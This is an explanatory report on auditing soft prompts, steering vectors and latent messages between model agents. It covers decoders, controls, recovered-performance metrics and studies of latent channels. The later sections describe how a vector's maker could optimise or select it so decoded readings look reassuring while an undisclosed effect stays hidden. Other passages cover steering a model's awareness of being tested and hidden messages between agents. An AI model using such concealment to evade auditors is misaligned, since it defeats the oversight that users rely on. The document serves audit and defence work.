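In the fourth auditing task for the oracles, the input was the difference between a fine-tuned model's hidden state and the original model's state on the same prompt. This difference resembles a steering vector and lacks much of the large component that hidden states share, a lack that caused errors in the SAEs. The oracles had not been trained on such differences, but they could still often identify the subject of the fine-tuning data. This is the most encouraging result for reading constructed vectors, but both hidden states came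 from text, and identifying a subject is much less informative than describing a behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on steered hidden states. They computed steering vectors from two matched prompts, only one of which told Claude Opus 4.6 that it was being tested, and added the vectors at every layer while Claude worked through six sets of test questions. The NLAs' explanations mentioned awareness of being tested more often when the researchers steered towards it and less often when they steered away from it, even where Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

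So an NLA can respond correctly to a hidden state that no text produces. Mishra and colleagues proved that adding such a vector almost surely creates a state of this kind. But the researchers who tested the NLA knew what the vector was for and counted mentions of that one subject. An auditor with an unknown vector would have to separate its effect from everything else in the explanations, including the false claims. The vector also came from prompts about testing, so it probably points in a direction that varies in ordinary text.

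An optimised vector need not do so. In the earlier toy example, every word had z = 0 and the soft prompt's effect came entirely from z. If someone trained an NLA on states like these, the reconstructor could always return z = 0 without any error, so the verbaliser would get no reward for mentioning z. Given a vector with a z of 10, the verbaliser would describe the other two numbers and omit z, the source of the vector's effect. Real hidden states probably vary at least slightly in every direction, but directions with very little variation contribute almost nothing to the training loss.

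An explanation could also omit a short steering vector and still give a good reconstruction. A steering vector one tenth as long as the hidden state it is added to, and at right angles to it, accounts for only about 1 per cent of the squared length of the sum. Giving the NLA the steering vector alone would avoid this problem, because the method scales every input to a standard length, but the vector would then lack the component that ordinary hidden states share. A trained verbaliser would probably still write fluent text, whereas a copy without that training produces nonsense, so the reader can tell that something is wrong.

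Only the translator by Kongsomjit and colleagues was trained on constructed vectors, and it may still fail to decode someone else's soft prompts. They used one program to train soft prompts for the translator and another for InSPEcT, and both methods gave worse results when they swapped the programs. This is a problem for auditors, who usually can't choose how a soft prompt was made.

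## Auditing a constructed vector

An audit tests specific claims about a vector. Suppose a company buys a soft prompt of 20 vectors that makes a language model sort news stories by topic. The seller claims that:

- the vectors contain the task of sorting stories into world, sports, business and technology
- they make the model name the right topic
- they do nothing else.

A decoded description is evidence for the first claim only. Checking the second requires running the model on stories with known topics. Tests can disprove the third claim but can't prove it.

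### Where the vector came from

The auditor should first record the exact model, the training examples, the loss, the starting values and the program that ran the search, because these details affect how to interpret later results. For example, the word nearest a vector may just be the token the search started from. The program matters too, as the translator by Kongsomjit and colleagues did worse on soft prompts from a different training program.

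An auditor who has the training examples can also train several new prompts from other random starting values. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) lists inconsistent performance across starting values among the method's known problems, so a single prompt may be unrepresentative. The new vectors will probably point in different directions from the seller's, so the auditor should compare the model's answers rather than the vectors. Suppose the new prompts agree with each other on 95 per cent of stories, but the seller's prompt agrees with them on only 90 per cent. If the extra disagreements mostly concern stories about one company, the seller's prompt probably does more than sort by topic. This comparison will miss a bias that comes from the training examples, because the new prompts will have it too.

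The auditor next measures the length of each vector and its distance from the token embeddings. The distance helps the auditor decide how much to trust tools trained on text, as does an SAE's reconstruction error on the hidden states that follow the prompt. A large distance is not in itself a sign of harm, because soft prompts often lie far from any token embedding. The retrained prompts provide a baseline. If their vectors have lengths between 8 and 12 and the seller's have a length of 60, the seller should be able to explain the difference.

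### Readings and their controls

The auditor should use several readers, because each makes its own mistakes. Kongsomjit and colleagues print readings of soft prompts for AGNews, which has the same four topics as the example:

| Reader | Topics named |
|---|---|
| InSPEcT | business, technology, sports, politics |
| Translator trained on lists of labels | technology, business, sports, world, contracts, agreements, deals, real, estate, area |
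| Translator trained on general tasks | world, sports, business, sci-tech, entertainment, health |

All three readers found business, sports and technology. Each also added topics the others did not, so the additions probably come from the readers rather than the vectors. The auditor can check this by giving the model stories about health or property and seeing which labels it chooses. InSPEcT was scored as finding all four labels, but the score counts matching words even when they aren't used as labels, and in the printed reading "world" appears only in phrases such as "the world of business".

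Each reader also needs controls:

- *A zero vector.* If a reader reports news topics when it receives only zeros, the topics come from the reader or its prompt. This control exposed the SAE features that appeared for every steering vector.
- *A random vector of the same length.* This shows what the reader makes of any input of that size.
- *A soft prompt for another task, such as grading film reviews.* This is the most demanding control, because the vectors are also optimised and equally unlike text. A good reader should now describe film reviews.

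A baseline can change how we interpret a result. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* examines a system of four agents that pass hidden states to each other. The hidden states contained information about whether an answer was correct, but the same information was equally present in a single agent working alone. Its presence therefore doesn't show that the agents communicate how reliable their answers are.

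The model's answer also depends on how the auditor asks about a vector. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes a small experiment in which ten soft vectors made a model add or multiply a list of numbers without any instruction. When the researchers asked the model about the vectors alone, it returned only a generic word. When a list of numbers followed the vectors, as in training, the model often described the task exactly. The auditor should therefore also ask about the news prompt with a story after it. The controls need the same story, because the story reveals that the task involves news.

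### Replacing the vector with its text

Next, the auditor gives the model the decoded text in place of the vector and calculates the recovered performance:

R = (A_text − A_none) / (A_vector − A_none)

The three values of A are the model's accuracy with the text, with the vector and with neither. R is 1 if the text works as well as the vector and 0 if it adds nothing. With invented numbers, suppose accuracy is 88 per cent with the vector, 40 per cent without it and 70 per cent with the text:

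R = (70 − 40) / (88 − 40) = 30 / 48 ≈ 0.63

The text leaves more than a third of the vector's effect unexplained. Dividing 70 by 88 would give 0.80, which is too high because it credits the text with accuracy the model already had. The 32 per cent that Kongsomjit and colleagues report for their translator is a ratio of this kind (0.22 / 0.70), so it isn't comparable with R. If a prompt with no information about the task scored 0.15, for instance, R would be 0.07 / 0.55, or about 0.13. They tested such a prompt, and 84 per cent of the translator's texts did at least as well. So did 47 per cent of InSPEcT's texts, many of which were nonsense.

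R depends heavily on the baseline. Without any instruction, the model might continue the story instead of naming a topic, in which case any text that lists the four labels would seem to explain a lot. A stricter baseline is the list of labels alone. If that gave 65 per cent accuracy in the invented example, R would fall to 5 / 23, or about 0.22, and the rest of the description would add little.

The text and the vector can have different effects even when R is 1. If both give 88 per cent accuracy but cause errors on different stories, the model's answers could differ on 24 per cent of stories. The auditor should also count how often the answers agree. If the auditor picks the best of several decoded texts, they should calculate R on stories that weren't used to pick it.

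R measures how a text affects the model, but not how well it informs a person. For example, the machine-only synonym "lack" shortened Gemma's answers, which few people would have predicted. Hu and colleagues test separately how informative a text is. They give a recovered prompt to a language model, which predicts five ways behaviour might have changed, and a judge model checks whether any of them matches the known trait. The score is the success rate over ten runs. The test is fairly lenient because it allows five guesses, and the same Claude model both guesses and judges, but a fluent text that suggests the wrong behaviour would still fail.

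### Behaviour outside the task

The auditor then looks for effects that the seller didn't mention. Useful inputs include stories in other languages, product reviews, ordinary questions, and pairs of stories that differ only in the name of a company or person. The auditor should compare the label probabilities as well as the final label, because changing a name could lower the probability of "business" from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing the label.

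An odd result may be a side effect of the task rather than a sign of a hidden function. For example, any news prompt might make the model answer "business" to a request for a recipe, because training rewarded only those four labels. The retrained prompts also help show which side effects come with the task. Decoded texts can suggest further tests, such as deleting a word from the stories if a reader mentioned it.

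### A full audit of messages between agents

Some systems use several copies of a model that pass vectors to each other instead of text. The vectors may be blended embeddings, hidden states or caches, which are the intermediate results that attention layers store for later positions. If the system becomes more accurate, its developers tend to credit the content of these messages. In July 2026, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, published an audit that tests this without decoding anything. They change the message just before it reaches the receiving model and keep everything else the same. The receiver gets one of four things:

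- no message
- the message that the sender produced for the current problem
- a message of similar length that the sender produced for another problem in the same test
- a message that the receiver produced for the current problem itself, with the same amount of computation.

They define five measures:

| Measure | What it compares | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and whether the sender's own answer was correct | Whether the message contains information about the sender |
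| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the current message and with none | Whether having a message matters |
| Causal influence | The receiver's predictions with the current message and another problem's | Whether it matters which message arrives |
| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the current message minus accuracy with another problem's | Whether the content helps |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the current message minus accuracy with the receiver's own | Whether a separate sender helps |

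The first measure is an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the sender's correctness. The next two use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions. The total effect on accuracy splits exactly into two parts:

current − none = (other − none) + (current − other)

The first part is what the system gains from any message of the right kind, and the second is the content-attributable gain.

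The design works for all three kinds of vector, but the experiments cover only the caches of one system, LatentMAS, with two sizes of Qwen3. The table gives the effects in percentage points. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and test | Problems | Total effect | Effect of another problem's message | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
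| 8B, GSM8K | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| 8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, receiving a message does harm, but the right content makes up for most of it, so the net effect is almost zero. Both effects were statistically distinguishable from zero. On MATH-500, the messages produce a large gain, but more than half of it remains when the message is about a different problem. One possible reason is that the experiment stopped solutions at 2,048 tokens and counted missing answers as wrong, so a message might help just by making the model answer sooner.

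The self-substitution gap measures how much more the receiver gains from the sender's message than from its own. On MATH-500, the gap was 6.67 points for the smaller model. The total effect was 15 points, so the receiver's own message added 8.33, exactly as much as a message about another problem. For the larger model, the gap was 10 points, equal to the total effect, so its own message added nothing. On GSM8K, the smaller model did slightly better with its own message than with the sender's.

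These figures are imprecise. Ten points on 40 problems is four problems, and the MATH-500 results come from a single run. Zhang and Emu set a one-point margin for calling an effect negligible, but every interval they plotted for the content gain and the self-substitution gap was too wide to fit within it. The prediction measures could not replace accuracy either, because a message could change the first predicted token a lot without improving the answers, and the reverse also happened.

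### Which control to trust

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, audited LatentMAS on a larger scale, with 500 problems per setting and three to five runs. They first checked that their method could detect content. The sender saw a list pairing four invented names with invented code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B was correct in all 1,500 attempts. With a cache for a different list, it was correct in 11 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and it usually gave the answer that the wrong list implied.

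On ordinary tests, which the receiver can solve alone, the cache's content hardly mattered. Swapping in another problem's cache changed accuracy by at most 1.52 points across seven combinations of Qwen3 model and test. In all seven, Cheng and colleagues could statistically rule out an effect larger than 2.8 points, the improvement reported for LatentMAS. For the smaller model on GSM8K, they estimated that the content added 1.52 points, while Zhang and Emu estimated 5.17. The problems and settings differed, but the larger study is probably closer to the truth.

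The choice of control made a big difference. On MedQA, a medical exam, replacing the cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.7 points, and a random cache with matching statistics left it with no correct answers in 2,500 attempts. Substituting another problem's cache lowered the score by only 0.4 points. An auditor who used only zeros or random numbers would have attributed to the cache's content an effect that any well-formed cache produces. Another system, C2C, gave a similar result on the name-matching task, with 345 correct answers out of 1,500 with the right cache, 341 with a wrong one and 90 with zeros.

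*Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) describes a related mistake, which is to infer that messages carry useful information because accuracy rises when someone who knows the right answers chooses, for each question, between the receiver's answer with a message and its answer without one. Any disturbance will turn some wrong answers into right ones by luck, and this selection keeps them. Changes that carry no useful information, such as reordering the answer options or sending the message for another question, produced a median of 76 per cent of the same gain when they altered equally many answers.

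The best control for the news prompt is therefore another optimised prompt. The closest equivalent to another problem's message would be a prompt trained on the same stories with their topic labels shuffled. It would have the same form and favour the same labels, but contain no rule for sorting stories.

Swaps can also confirm a specific claim about content. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) studied models that revise a whole answer over several passes instead of writing it word by word. In one task, the first agent knew which of ten codes to report and the second had the list of codes. When the researchers changed a code in the list, the first agent reported the new code every time. They also split the two facts needed for a science question between two agents. Accuracy was 72.6 per cent without messages, 80.8 per cent with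 the right messages and 46.8 per cent with messages for other questions, so the receiver evidently relied on what the messages contained.

This is stronger evidence of content than a fluent description, because the researchers predicted how a particular change would alter the answer. But they had trained the channel for each task and could produce a new message whenever they changed a fact. An auditor with only one finished soft prompt can't produce new messages this way. Retraining a prompt with "sports" and "business" exchanged would show how the training examples shape it, but not what the seller's vectors contain.

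### When the reader is part of the objective

A reading is weak evidence if the vector's maker optimised for it. Every reading method reduces thousands of numbers to a few words, so many different vectors have the same reading. If the maker adds a loss term that rewards a particular reading, the optimiser searches those vectors for one that also has the desired effect. The reading then reflects the maker's choice, regardless of what the vector does. *Prompt Waywardness* showed this failure in nearest-word projection.

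This can happen without anyone intending it. When Patel and colleagues rewarded a prompt only for being predictable text, the result was the word "Options" followed by "Info" over and over, which satisfied the measure of readability but gave a reader no information. Selection has the same effect as an extra loss term. If a developer trains 50 prompts and releases the one with the most reassuring description, that description is no longer independent evidence, even though it wasn't part of the loss. A high decoder score isn't independent evidence either if the developer used that decoder to choose the vector.

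The auditor can reduce the problem by keeping some readers and test inputs secret from the maker. It is also harder to score well on recovered performance with an empty text, because the text has to make the model more accurate. But a maker could optimise for a high R on news stories and still leave the vector with an additional effect on other inputs.

### Effects that no test has triggered

Testing more inputs makes an undisclosed effect less likely, but no finite number of tests can rule one out. If the auditor tries n randomly chosen stories and finds no such effect, the usual statistical bound gives 95 per cent confidence that it occurs in fewer than about 3/n of such stories. With 3,000 stories, the bound is one in 1,000. The auditor would probably miss an effect that appears on one story in a million, because 3,000 tests have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a story.

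The bound also applies only to stories like those in the sample. If the effect depends on a phrase that never appears in ordinary news, random sampling won't reveal it. A test also can't detect a change that the auditor doesn't measure. Cheng and colleagues' method can show that one particular effect is smaller than a chosen margin on one kind of input, but showing that the vector does nothing else would require ruling out every other effect on every input. Even a successful audit applies only to the tested model, since the same vector may act differently after an update.

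Auditing matters most when the vector comes from someone the user has no reason to trust. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, argue that soft prompts, because people can't interpret them, could make deployed models vulnerable to malicious manipulation. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, recommends treating vectors from outside an organisation as untrusted input, which includes recording their origin, limiting their size and checking that nobody has altered them in transit. Liu also points out that an unaltered vector from a verified sender can still be harmful.

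The user can also limit what the vector can do. If the surrounding software accepts only the four topic labels, the worst the news prompt can do is choose the wrong one. A user who has the training examples can use one of the retrained prompts instead of the seller's vectors. The retrained prompt may have its own faults, but it contains nothing the seller added to the vectors.
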